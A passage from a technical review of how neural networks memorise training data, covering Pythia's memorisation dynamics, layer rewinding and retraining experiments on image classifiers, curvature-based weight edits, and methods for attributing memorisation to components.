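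The logarithm appears because a random head starts with an alignment of only about 1/√D with any given direction. If small alignments grow exponentially, the time they take to become large is proportional to ln D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads needed about 1 unit of time to find the average direction and about 10 to start specialising. Increasing D to a million would make the second period only about 1.5 times as long. Once they start specialising, the heads learn the variations in order of strength.

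Every step in this model uses new data, as nearly every step of pre-training does, so heads can specialise in stages without repeated examples or overfitting. Some heads never specialise, and their outputs add noise to the prediction. Sagitova and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing many heads from trained transformers had little effect, which would make sense if many heads stay redundant. However, both tasks have a built-in ranking of patterns by strength, and nobody has measured such a ranking in ordinary text.

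### Simple word statistics in Pythia

Why do word pairs come first? Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived approximate formulas for the weights of a transformer without MLP layers during its first few steps. The formulas use three kinds of statistics from the training text:

- how often one token directly follows another, such as "ball" after "red"
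- how similar two tokens are in what comes before them, which makes words like "car" and "truck" interchangeable
- how often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text than another, such as "pond" before "fish".

If the weights start close to zero, then after s steps with learning rate η, the weights that produce the output are approximately

sη · (word-pair statistics).

After s steps at learning rate η, the matrices that determine what each layer copies have grown in proportion to s(s − 1)η²/2, and the weights that determine which tokens it attends to have grown roughly as (sη)⁴/8 once s is large. With η = 0.005, the multipliers after four steps are 0.02 for the output weights, 0.00015 for the copying matrices and about 0.000000007 for the attention weights. They fall in this order because the gradient for the copying matrices contains the output weights, which are still tiny, and the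 gradient for the attention scores contains both the output weights and the copying matrices.

The output weights can start learning to predict word pairs immediately, because this requires only the identity of the current token. Longer phrases take longer because they require attention to earlier tokens. In this theory, the network starts fitting its predictions before it has built any new features, whereas in the two-step proof the features came first.

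The guarantee covers only about five steps for the team's three-layer test model, with inputs of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005. In practice, the formulas stayed accurate for much longer. After 100 epochs on simple children's stories at ten times that learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights was still above 0.7, and the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

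Im and colleagues then tested the predictions on Pythia-1.4B, which does have MLP layers. They passed each token through the model on its own and compared the similarities between tokens in every layer with those predicted from text statistics. Early in pre-training, the two agreed closely in every layer. The attention weights also agreed with the predictions, except in the first layer. The layers later moved away from these simple statistics, starting with the earlier ones, but kept much of the original structure for a long time.

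This result shows when layers move away from a simple starting point, not when they reach their final form, so it differs from the similar finding that the lower layers of image classifiers settle first. The heads also followed a different order. In the three layers that the team examined head by head, heads first became different from each other in the middle layer, so Pythia doesn't seem to develop in a single sweep from bottom to top. The test ran each token through the model alone, so it can't detect how the layers learn to use context.

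### When Pythia memorises a passage

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed individual passages through the pre-training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. They call a passage extractable if a model that is given the passage's first 32 tokens, and always chooses the most likely next token, produces the following 32 exactly. They left out computer code and passages with repeating patterns, which a model may be able to continue without having memorised them.

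For each model, they compared four groups of 32 passages:

| Group | Copies in the training data | Extractable from the finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | Yes |
| Recollected | Up to 5 | Yes |
| Duplicated controls | More than 5 | No |
| Other controls | Up to 5 | No |

In Pythia-1B, the average loss on the recited passages had diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on the recollected passages had done so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost double the share for the controls.

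Exact extraction came later for many passages, partly because it requires all 32 tokens to be correct. A model that got each token right with probability 0.98, with independent errors, would pass only about 52% of the time. The strict test is also fragile. Between 10% and 20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as extractable failed it here, apparently because slight numerical differences between computers changed a few tokens.

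The team compared memorisation with more general learning using BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Pythia's score first levelled off at around step 10,000. The team concluded that much of the memorisation happens while the model is learning basic grammar, or even before.

That conclusion is more convincing for the recited passages than for the recollected ones. If five copies of a passage are scattered at random through the training data, there is at most about a 5% chance that the model has seen any of them by step 1,000. By step 10,000, it would still not have seen most of these passages. The early gap for the recollected group therefore probably means these passages were easier to predict from the start, which could also explain why the model later memorised them from so few copies. Early memorisation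 is much more plausible for recited passages, which may have thousands of copies.

### How one update changes the loss on a passage

Eichin and colleagues also asked why some passages need so many copies. Their method splits the effect of a training step on a passage into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity) · (update size) · (alignment).

Sensitivity is the length of the passage's average gradient, taken along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Averaging along the whole line makes the formula exact instead of an approximation for small steps. Update size is how far the weights move. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the average gradient and the vector the optimiser subtracts from the weights. It is positive if the update lowers the loss on the passage and negative if it raises it. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update size of 0.01, an alignment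 of 0.35 lowers the loss by 0.007, while an alignment of −0.05 raises it by 0.001.

A training step adds up contributions from every sequence in the batch, from weight decay, and from momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates. Because the formula applies to each contribution separately, researchers can estimate how much a passage gains from its own appearance in the batch and how much it loses to the other contributions. They can also split the result by layer.

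Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all four groups. Alignment differed more. When a passage was itself in the batch, the alignment between its gradient and the resulting contribution was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for both control groups through most of later training. (With plain gradient descent and tiny steps, it would be close to 1 for every passage. It is lower here because Pythia's optimiser rescales the step for each weight separately.)

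Other training text affected recited and recollected passages differently. Until step 128, it helped the model predict the recited passages. From step 256 onwards, it increasingly hindered those predictions, as did weight decay. For the recollected passages, its average effect stayed near zero. This suggests that the model keeps losing recited passages and has to relearn them from new copies, while it stores recollected ones in directions that other text rarely disturbs. Forgetting was weaker in larger models, which may be one reason they memorise more.

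The memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where their own updates were also best aligned with them. Forgetting of recited passages was also concentrated in the first four layers. Layers across the network contributed, but the lower ones were the most involved.

As a check, the team trained a linear classifier to tell the 64 memorised passages from the 64 controls. Given only the loss at step 10,000, it classified 84.4% of the passages correctly. Adding sensitivity, update size and alignment raised this to 90.6%, a difference of eight passages. For the biggest model, accuracy rose more, from 77.3% to 88.3%.

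They also zeroed the weights that had contributed most to lowering the loss on the memorised passages. When they chose these weights using only checkpoints up to step 2,000, zeroing about 0.02% of the weights outside the input embeddings in the finished Pythia-1B made almost all the passages impossible to extract. With later checkpoints, zeroing 0.002% was enough. The smaller interventions raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1.

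These weights more likely belong to a shared mechanism that the model needs to recite any passage than contain the passages themselves. By step 2,000, the model had probably not yet been trained on most of the recollected passages, so weights chosen at that point couldn't already contain them. The team found other signs of a shared mechanism. Most of the chosen weights were in attention layers, and in Pythia-1B, zeroing a single head in the first layer left only a handful of passages extractable, though it also raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. No single head had this effect in the models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

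The updates in this analysis are simulated. Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues left out momentum and estimated the rescaling of each weight's step from 256 sequences. At each checkpoint, they inserted the passages into a batch from the end of the training data and calculated the effect of one training step. The results describe how the model would respond to a passage at that checkpoint, not how it responded when the passage appeared in training. The study also covers only exact wording, so it doesn't show when the model learns a fact, which it can know without being able to recite any particular sentence about it.

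### Is there a late phase of memorisation?

Small transformers can still learn in the order seen in image classifiers. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained three of them for a million steps on an artificial language. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten, and every sentence has six words whose categories follow one of two permitted sequences.

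A model that assigns equal probability to every word needs 6 · log₂ 60, or about 35.4 bits, to specify a sentence. A model that has learned the grammar needs log₂(2 · 10⁶), or about 20.9 bits. All permitted sentences are equally likely under the grammar, so a model that needs fewer than 20.9 bits per training sentence must have memorised something about those sentences. This is a much cleaner test of memorisation than is possible with real text.

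In all three models, the loss on training sentences and the loss on new ones fell together towards 20.9 bits. Both stayed close to that level in the smallest model. In the other two, the loss on training sentences later fell below it while the loss on new ones rose above it, and this divergence was greatest in the largest model. In a related experiment, the largest model first arranged its word vectors so that even artificial vectors between those of real words led to sensible predictions. It later lost this structure as it memorised, which resembles the "feature unlearning" in Montanari and Urbani's theory.

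Pythia probably learns in a different order because of how often patterns occur in its training data. In the artificial language, the grammar appears in every sentence, no training sentence is much more common than another, and the model learns the grammar long before it finishes memorising. In real text, a software licence can appear thousands of times, more often than many rare words and constructions, so a model can memorise the licence while it still has a lot of English to learn. If so, the counting argument that explained why classifiers learn true labels first also explains why Pythia learns some passages so early.

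Part of the timing claim therefore holds in pre-training. The model learns common and simple patterns before rare and complicated ones, and its attention heads take on different roles in stages. But there is little sign of a separate memorisation period, or of a period in which the model builds features before it uses them. Implicit regularisation may affect which patterns the model learns first, but it can't depend on the model first fitting its training data perfectly, because that never happens in pre-training.

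Memorising may even get easier as pre-training continues. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some much more common than others, and then replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, learned some of the new sequences from a single presentation. The two sets had no content in common, so the model must have learned something reusable about how to memorise.

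Nguyen and colleagues also tested where this happens, and their results come closest in this setting to showing a division between components. They took a one-layer model that had been trained on both sets and had forgotten the first. They replaced its MLP weights with those from just before the switch and kept the attention weights from the end of training. Accuracy on the first set rose above chance again. Linear probes also identified new sequences much better from the output of the attention heads than from the output of the MLP. They conclude that attention learns general features for telling sequences apart, while the MLP stores the sequences themselves.

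If Pythia works the same way, zeroing an attention head could stop it from reproducing passages that are still stored in its MLP layers. But random bits contain no grammar or meaning, so the experiment can't show whether the weights that store a passage in a real language model also have other functions.

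## Resetting, removing and editing parts of trained networks

When Nguyen and colleagues restored a transformer's earlier MLP weights, the model recovered some of the sequences it had forgotten. Other researchers have used this method, called rewinding, to find where image classifiers store wrong labels. They return one layer's weights to an earlier checkpoint, leave the rest as trained, and see what changes. One team concluded that memorisation happens mostly in the last layers, and another that it is scattered across the network.

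### The case for the last layers

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with half of the training labels shuffled. Their main network, a VGG-16, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three linear ones. They trained it until it fitted the wrong labels too.

They first measured how easily a linear boundary could separate whole groups of photographs in each layer. A layer with N features has a manifold capacity of P/N if, when P groups of 50 photographs are each assigned at random to one of two sides, a linear boundary can separate the sides half the time. If the photographs in each group have nothing in common, the capacity is about 0.04, because a linear boundary in N dimensions can split about 2N unrelated points, which is enough for 2N/50 groups.

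At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the network treated the mislabelled photographs like new ones. Their true classes became easier to separate from layer to layer, while the separability of their wrong labels stayed close to 0.04 throughout. By the end of training, the wrong labels had become easier to separate in the last few layers and the true classes harder. The early layers had hardly changed, even though they still received large gradients while the network was memorising.

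If the last layers do the memorising, rewinding them should undo it. Stephenson and colleagues rewound only the last convolutional layer of the trained VGG-16, and its test accuracy rose to more than 90% of the best it had reached during training. The three linear layers, which they left as trained, contain about 19.3 million weights, compared with 2.4 million in the rewound layer. Test accuracy therefore recovered even though most of the weights near the output kept their final values.

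The experiment was repeated on two other architectures. Rewinding the last layer of an AlexNet recovered a large part of the lost test accuracy, and the last two layers of a ResNet-18 showed the effect.

Rewinding also showed that changes to the weights in VGG-16's early layers kept improving the network's accuracy until late in training, although those layers' activations seemed to have stabilised early. Raghu and colleagues' finding that lower layers settle first therefore applies to activations but may not apply to weights.

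Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, reached a similar conclusion without changing any weights. At each layer, they found the 30 training photographs whose activations were closest to those of a given photograph, and took the most common label among them. The photograph's prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. If the most common label for the mislabelled cat is "cat" in the first three layers and "truck" from the fourth onwards, its prediction depth is four.

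When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the votes in a VGG-16 changed from layer to layer much as the network's predictions had changed during training. The early layers grouped mislabelled photographs with their true classes, while the late layers grouped them with the wrong classes they had been assigned. More generally, the network tended to learn examples with a large prediction depth late in training. The researchers took this as support for the view that early layers generalise and later layers memorise.

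But a vote among 30 neighbours can only change once the network has moved the cat among photographs labelled "truck". An earlier layer might respond slightly to the odd patch of background that later layers use to identify this photograph, but not enough to change the photograph's neighbours. Prediction depth shows the layer at which the wrong answer wins the vote, which may be well after the layer that first helps to produce that answer.

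The layer at which a network groups examples by class also depends on how it was trained. Baldock and colleagues trained a network with a very small learning rate and a loss that stops rewarding it once the right class scores highest. This network grouped its training photographs by class only in its last layers, so late grouping is not unique to memorised examples.

### The case against

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the last-layer hypothesis in several ways. They trained a ResNet-9, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer for 50 epochs, usually with 10% of the labels wrong, and examined what happened to the wrong labels.

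In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the mislabelled 10% of the photographs contributed about as much to each layer's gradient as the other 90%. The two contributions pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time the network was memorising. The wrong labels did not affect any one layer markedly more than the rest.

This is weak evidence about where a network memorises, because whenever the total gradient is close to zero, the two contributions must nearly cancel in every layer, regardless of where the network will eventually store the wrong labels. The same was true in the earlier calculation for a single class.

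The rewinding results are more informative. During the first 30 epochs, the networks predicted the assigned wrong label for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled examples. Yet when the team rewound one of the final layers of a trained network to a checkpoint from those epochs, the network still predicted the wrong labels for most of them. The layers that mattered most varied between architectures, and they were also important for correctly labelled examples.

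In a third experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others and retrained the reset layer only on correctly labelled examples. If only that layer had stored a wrong label, such as "truck" for a cat, the network should no longer have given that answer. But for most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the wrong labels for nearly 100% of the mislabelled examples. The reset layer was retrained without those examples, so the frozen layers must have contained enough information to produce the wrong answers.

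Neural collapse may explain why this works for the output layer. If the lower layers have already moved the mislabelled cat's activations close to those of trucks, an output layer trained only on real trucks will classify the cat as a truck too. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that most memorisation happened in the layers before the last one.

If the wrong labels return in the retraining test, the other layers must have been enough to recover them. A failure to return doesn't show that those layers were insufficient, because the retrained layer may have found a different solution that fits the correct examples. When one layer of an MNIST network was retrained, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% and then fell below 10%, so the same frozen layers were compatible with both outcomes.

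### A few neurons per wrong label

Maini and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible for individual predictions. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, they switched off neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that seemed most important to the prediction, until the prediction changed. In convolutional layers, they switched off whole channels, each a set of neurons that applies the same filter across the image. At each step, they also tried to preserve the network's predictions on other photographs.

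Changing the network's prediction required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled photograph and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the neurons behind a wrong label also did less damage to predictions on the rest of the training set. The neurons were spread across several layers, and the layers involved were similar for both kinds of photograph.

The difference between 5.1 and 15.7 may partly reflect how close each prediction was to changing. In the signal-and-noise model, the signal supports a correct label but works against a wrong one, so a network should usually predict wrong labels by a smaller margin. Removing a few neurons could then change the prediction to the true class, even if many other neurons had helped to store the wrong label. The experiment shows that a few neurons can determine a memorised answer, but not that they store the whole memory.

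The team also studied correctly labelled but atypical examples, such as a hairless cat. When they retrained any single layer without these examples, the network still classified all of them correctly. The learning of atypical examples seems to be at least as hard to trace to one layer as the learning of mislabelled ones, such as a cat labelled "truck".

### Can both results be right?

After rewinding, Stephenson and colleagues mainly reported accuracy on new photographs, while Maini and colleagues reported how many of the wrong training labels the network still reproduced. Rewinding a layer could improve accuracy on new photographs and still leave many wrong labels recoverable. The last convolutional layer might distort the features of new photographs while it learns to fit the wrong labels, and rewinding it would reduce that distortion. Other layers might still contain enough information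 to recover many of the wrong labels.

They also trained their networks differently:

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure after rewinding | Accuracy on new photographs | Accuracy on the wrong training labels |
| Labels affected | Half, shuffled | Usually 10%, all wrong |
| Main networks | VGG-16 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer |
| Training | Up to 1,000 epochs with Adam | 50 epochs with SGD |
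| Datasets | Mainly CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) |

The architecture may matter because ResNets and transformers have skip connections. Rewinding one of their blocks changes only the correction that block adds, whereas everything in a VGG-16 has to pass through the rewound layer. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Stephenson and colleagues also saw the effect in a ResNet-18.

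To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to rewind the same layers of the same network and report both measures. The existing results are consistent with the wrong answer becoming dominant in the last layers but depending on weights throughout the network. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that one late layer contains the whole memory.

### Ranking weight directions by curvature

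*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removed directions in weight matrices rather than layers or neurons. It divided the weight matrices of language models and vision transformers into directions and removed those with low average curvature.

Suppose that a weight matrix W receives the input vector a, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Each direction in the matrix responds to one pattern of inputs, v, and adds to one pattern of outputs, u. Its curvature, averaged over the data, is approximately

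curvature ≈ average of (u · g)² × average of (v · a)².

The first factor measures how much the loss depends on the output pattern, and the second measures how strongly the input pattern occurs. The formula comes from K-FAC, a standard approximation that avoids calculating the curvature for every pair of weights. For the language models, the team estimated the averages from about 20 million tokens. The method doesn't require knowing which passages the model has memorised, because it can calculate the gradients using outputs sampled from the model's own predictions.

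Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature, since a small change to the weights can destroy an exact memory. Averaging curvature over many passages reverses the ranking. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one passage and zero for 999,999 others has an average curvature of 0.001. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage has an average of 1, so it ranks far higher.

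The measurements supported this, but the difference was modest. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the lowest-ranked half of the input patterns responded about 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the top 10% responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both groups responded to both kinds of text.

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. In each matrix, they kept the highest-curvature directions that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the weights along all the others to zero. They chose these layers by trying different edits on passages they knew the model had memorised, so the procedure as a whole still used some examples of memorisation.

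### What the curvature edit removes

The team first tested recitation on passages that the unedited model could almost always complete exactly. Some came from its pre-training data and others were well-known historical quotations. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to remove. They also compared it with a simpler edit that uses no data and keeps only the largest components of each matrix, found by singular value decomposition (SVD).

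| OLMo-2 7B | Recites training passages | Recites quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so the curvature edit increased the loss by about 0.18. This made the model noticeably worse at prediction, but the edit also suppressed quotations it had not been given as targets. BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those on its list and much less well on the quotations.

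The SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit on this model, so this result alone is not strong evidence that curvature is the right way to divide the weights. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-weight version, where it reduced recitation of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

The edit had very different effects on other abilities:

| Task | Accuracy as a share of the unedited model's |
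|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem, the edited model had to work out how many sheep three cities had in total. It followed the same steps as the unedited model and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rare facts. It fell by 78% for company chief executives but hardly changed for common facts, such as the largest city in a country.

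The model may have learned a real rule for arithmetic rather than memorised answers, because a rule can also have low average curvature if the model seldom uses it. The network trained on modular addition used its five frequencies on every question, whereas a language model that had learned a similar rule would use it on only a small share of its text. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they removed could contain precise arithmetic mechanisms as well as memorised answers. Ranking directions by curvature separates widely used ones from narrowly used ones, which only roughly matches the distinction between general rules and memorised details.

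They also don't claim that the edit erases memories permanently, because further training may bring them back. When they started the prompt at a different point in a passage, the edited model reproduced about 13 tokens in a row on average, up from about 7.

### The same edit on wrong labels

A vision transformer gives a cleaner test because the wrong labels are known. Merullo and colleagues trained one on ImageNet with 10% random labels, then edited the MLPs in the first and last of its 12 blocks:

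| | Gives the wrong training label | Gives the true label instead | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The first two columns cover only the mislabelled training photographs. After the curvature edit, the network classified two thirds of them correctly, which for the cat mislabelled "truck" would mean answering "cat" again. This is much stronger evidence of a division than the language-model results, because the edit removed nearly all the memorised labels and improved accuracy on new photographs. Here the division is between directions in weight space that share the same layers and neurons.

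The study also bears on the dispute about the last layers. Editing either the earliest or the latest layers worked better than editing the middle ones, and editing the first and last blocks together worked best, so both blocks evidently matter. Stronger weight decay during training usually made the directions more specialised, so the success of such an edit depends partly on how the network was trained.

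### Wrong answers that depend on the right ones

A memory that researchers can remove may still depend on mechanisms they want to keep. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in small transformers trained from scratch on two artificial tasks with 5% wrong answers. One task was adding pairs of four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the boss of Adam's neighbour?" using separate facts stated in the training text.

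In both tasks, the networks first gave the right answers even to training questions labelled with wrong answers, then memorised the wrong answers. By step 4,000, the addition network gave the true sums for nearly 100% of the mislabelled problems, and it began memorising the wrong sums after step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still answered new questions correctly.

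The addition network's activations still contained correct answers. Du and colleagues converted the activations of each of its four layers directly into a predicted first digit. After the third layer, this gave the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled problems and the memorised one for about 10%. After the last layer, it gave the memorised digit almost every time. The network seems to have begun computing the correct sum before producing the wrong one. Similarly, Baldock and colleagues' image classifiers treated mislabelled photographs as members of their true classes until the late layers.

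A probe can't show whether the wrong answer depends on the right calculation, so the team intervened on the other task. The network has to identify Adam's neighbour to answer a new question about the neighbour's boss, but it could in principle skip this step when it has memorised a wrong answer to the question. When the team removed the information about the neighbour's identity from the activations, the network became less likely to give correct answers and also less likely to give memorised wrong ones. The effect on the memorised answers was smaller, but still substantial.

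The team also traced which connections between components the network needed for each kind of answer. About 19% of all connections mattered for correct answers to new questions. Memorising wrong answers reused nearly all of these and added another 19% that mattered only for the memorised answers.

In the addition network, Du and colleagues found neurons that had changed their response to particular problems but otherwise behaved much as before. One problem was 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564, but the answer in the training data was 6108. The most influential neuron responded strongly to many sums in the correct range. Its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 before the network memorised the wrong answer to 0.18 afterwards, and this change helped to produce the error.

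This also suggests a way to remove the memorised answers without removing the neurons. When the team replaced the activations of the finished network's late MLP neurons with those from an early checkpoint, memorisation fell sharply. Accuracy on new problems stayed at 100%, so the replacement did little harm to the general mechanism, even though damaging that mechanism had also damaged the memorised answers.

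Doshi and colleagues' modular-addition network, by contrast, kept its memorised wrong answers after they removed the neurons that applied the rule. Whether memories depend on general mechanisms may therefore vary with the task and the architecture. Du and colleagues' networks were also far smaller than current language models, and most of the analysis covered only the first token of each answer.

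### Training designs that force a separation

Another approach is to decide before training which neurons should memorise, as Maini and colleagues did with a method called example-tied dropout. In each layer, some neurons are always active and learn from every example. The rest are memorisation neurons. Each training example has its own small set of these, which are active only when the network trains on that example. After training, the experimenter switches off all the memorisation neurons.

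In the running example, the network can fit the wrong label "truck" using neurons that the other cats don't share. Updates from those cats then don't tend to undo the change. If the network used the shared neurons instead, every update from a correctly labelled cat would tend to reverse the change.

The team trained a ResNet-9 in this way with 10% wrong labels:

| | Correct training labels | Wrong training labels | New images |
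|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all neurons | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, memorisation neurons off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, all neurons | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, memorisation neurons off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |

The separation may be even cleaner than these figures suggest, because some of the edited network's answers could match the wrong labels by chance. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 17.3% of new photographs. If it misclassified the same share of the mislabelled photographs, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.9% of its answers would match the wrong labels. On MNIST, the same calculation gives about 0.1%, which would account for all the remaining matches.

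The 9-point drop on CIFAR-10 photographs that kept their original labels means that the network no longer classified roughly 4,100 of them correctly. Most of these were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. The memorisation neurons had therefore stored useful exceptions as well as errors, so switching them off might also remove what the network had learned from an unusual example such as a hairless cat.

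Increasing the shared group from 10% to 60% of the neurons in each layer raised accuracy on the correct CIFAR-10 labels after the edit from about 84% to 93%, but also raised accuracy on the wrong labels from about 3% to 5%. With more shared neurons, the network kept more of the unusual examples and more of the errors.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The method assigns each text sequence its own "sink" neurons, which train together with the shared neurons when that sequence appears. In ordinary training, the loss on a memorised sequence repeatedly fell when the model saw it and rose again as the model trained on other text. With sink neurons, the model memorised sequences faster and forgot them less, because other text activated those neurons less often. Eichin and colleagues found that other text tends to erase the passages Pythia recites, which suggests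 why shielding the sink neurons from other text would help.

The paper also derives an upper bound on how much the shared neurons memorise and a lower bound on how much the sink neurons memorise. The upper bound depends on the fraction of neurons that the method masks.

These designs show that a network can keep much of its memorisation in chosen neurons and still generalise well, but not that ordinary training produces this separation. Maini and colleagues also trained comparable networks with ordinary dropout or with only 40% of the usual weights. Both fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels, and neither had a designated group of neurons that an experimenter could switch off.

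## Telling which component does which work

Ordinary training doesn't reserve any neurons for memorisation, so researchers have to work out afterwards which components do it. They can read every weight and run the network as often as they like, but they still disagree, partly because "which component stores the wrong label?" can mean several different things.

### Four tests

| Test | What the experimenter does | What a positive result leaves open |
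|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removes the component and checks whether the network can still do the job | The component may be needed for many other jobs too |
| Sufficiency | Keeps the component, disables the others and checks whether the job still gets done | Other components may be able to do the same job |
| Updates | Adds up how much training improved the job by changing the component | The finished network may no longer rely on those changes |
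| Readability | Trains a probe on the component's activations | The rest of the network may ignore the information |

Much of the conflict over where networks memorise comes from comparing the results of different tests. Rewinding a layer tests whether the later changes to its weights were necessary, while Maini and colleagues' retraining experiment tested whether the other layers were sufficient.

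The tests can also disagree in a network with only three relevant units. Suppose each unit adds 1 to the score for "truck" on the mislabelled photograph of a cat, and the network answers "truck" if the score is above 1.5.

| Units left | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 3 | Truck |
| Any two | 2 | Truck |
| Any one | 1 | Cat |

Any two of the three units are sufficient, because together they give a score of 2, so no single unit is necessary or sufficient by itself. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time, putting each back before removing the next, would conclude that none of them mattered. If the experimenter left the first one out, each of the other two would seem essential.

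An additive score instead gives each unit a third of the credit, because each supplies 1 of the 3 points. This is fair, but it doesn't show that removing one unit leaves the answer unchanged while removing two changes it.

### Crediting each weight with its share of the learning

The updates test asks which weights training used to do the job. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced a way to measure this called loss change allocation. At each training step, the credit for weight i is

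creditᵢ = (gradient of the training loss for weight i) × (change in weight i).

If the gradient is −2 and the weight rises by 0.01, the credit is −0.02, meaning the weight lowered the loss by 0.02. A weight that moves while its gradient is zero gets no credit. The credits for all weights and steps should add up to the total change in the loss.

The parameters' contributions don't add up to the actual change in the loss if they are calculated only from the gradient at the start of each step, because the gradient changes as the parameters move. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this calculation overstated the fall in the loss more than tenfold. Lan and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and split the step further where necessary. This brought the error below 0.1%.

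In a ResNet and a small network on MNIST, both trained with SGD, only about half of the weights helped lower the loss at any step. The average was 50.7% for the ResNet and 57.8% for the MNIST network. No group of weights helped consistently. A typical weight lowered the loss on about half of the steps and raised it on the others.

Some whole layers raised the loss over the course of training. In ten repeated runs of the ResNet, these were the first and last layers. When the team froze the first layer at its random starting weights, it no longer raised the loss, but the other layers lowered the loss by less and the network did no better. Freezing the last layer lowered the final training loss. The team suspected that this layer was reacting too late to changes elsewhere, so they reduced its momentum, which made its updates depend on more recent gradients. The last layer then began to lower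 the loss, and its neighbours eventually began to raise it. A layer's measured effect on the loss therefore depends on how the other layers are training, so it is hard to treat it as a measure of what that layer contributes on its own.

The measure also showed that the layers of the MNIST network often made their greatest progress on the same steps. For a given digit, an average of 9.4 of these peaks lined up across all three layers, compared with 0.4 when the team shifted each layer's peaks at random by up to two steps. This result concerns individual steps, so lower layers may still settle earlier over many epochs.

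The order of learning affects the credit too. Suppose that the three units in the example learn one after another, each growing from 0 to 1, and that the loss is

loss = ln(1 + e^(1.5 − score)).

The loss falls from 1.70 to 0.97 as the first unit grows, to 0.47 as the second grows, and to 0.20 as the third grows. Crediting each unit with the drop that occurs as it grows gives 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, although the three units are identical in the finished network.

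Eichin and colleagues found a larger gap of this kind when they split up the changes in Pythia's loss. The input embeddings received the biggest updates, so a ranking by credit mostly picked out embedding weights. But when the team zeroed those weights, the model got worse at predicting ordinary text as fast as it lost the memorised passages. They concluded that the large updates were a by-product of training rather than part of how the model recites, so they left the embeddings out when they searched for the weights behind recitation.

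Different tests may also explain why studies of language models point to different layers. Eichin and colleagues pointed to the lower layers based on updates and sensitivity. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) used attention weights to trace the exact output of memorised tokens to short-range connections in the last layers. A model's lower layers could store what it needs to recognise a passage, while its last layers pick the exact next word.

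### Planting a memory in known weights

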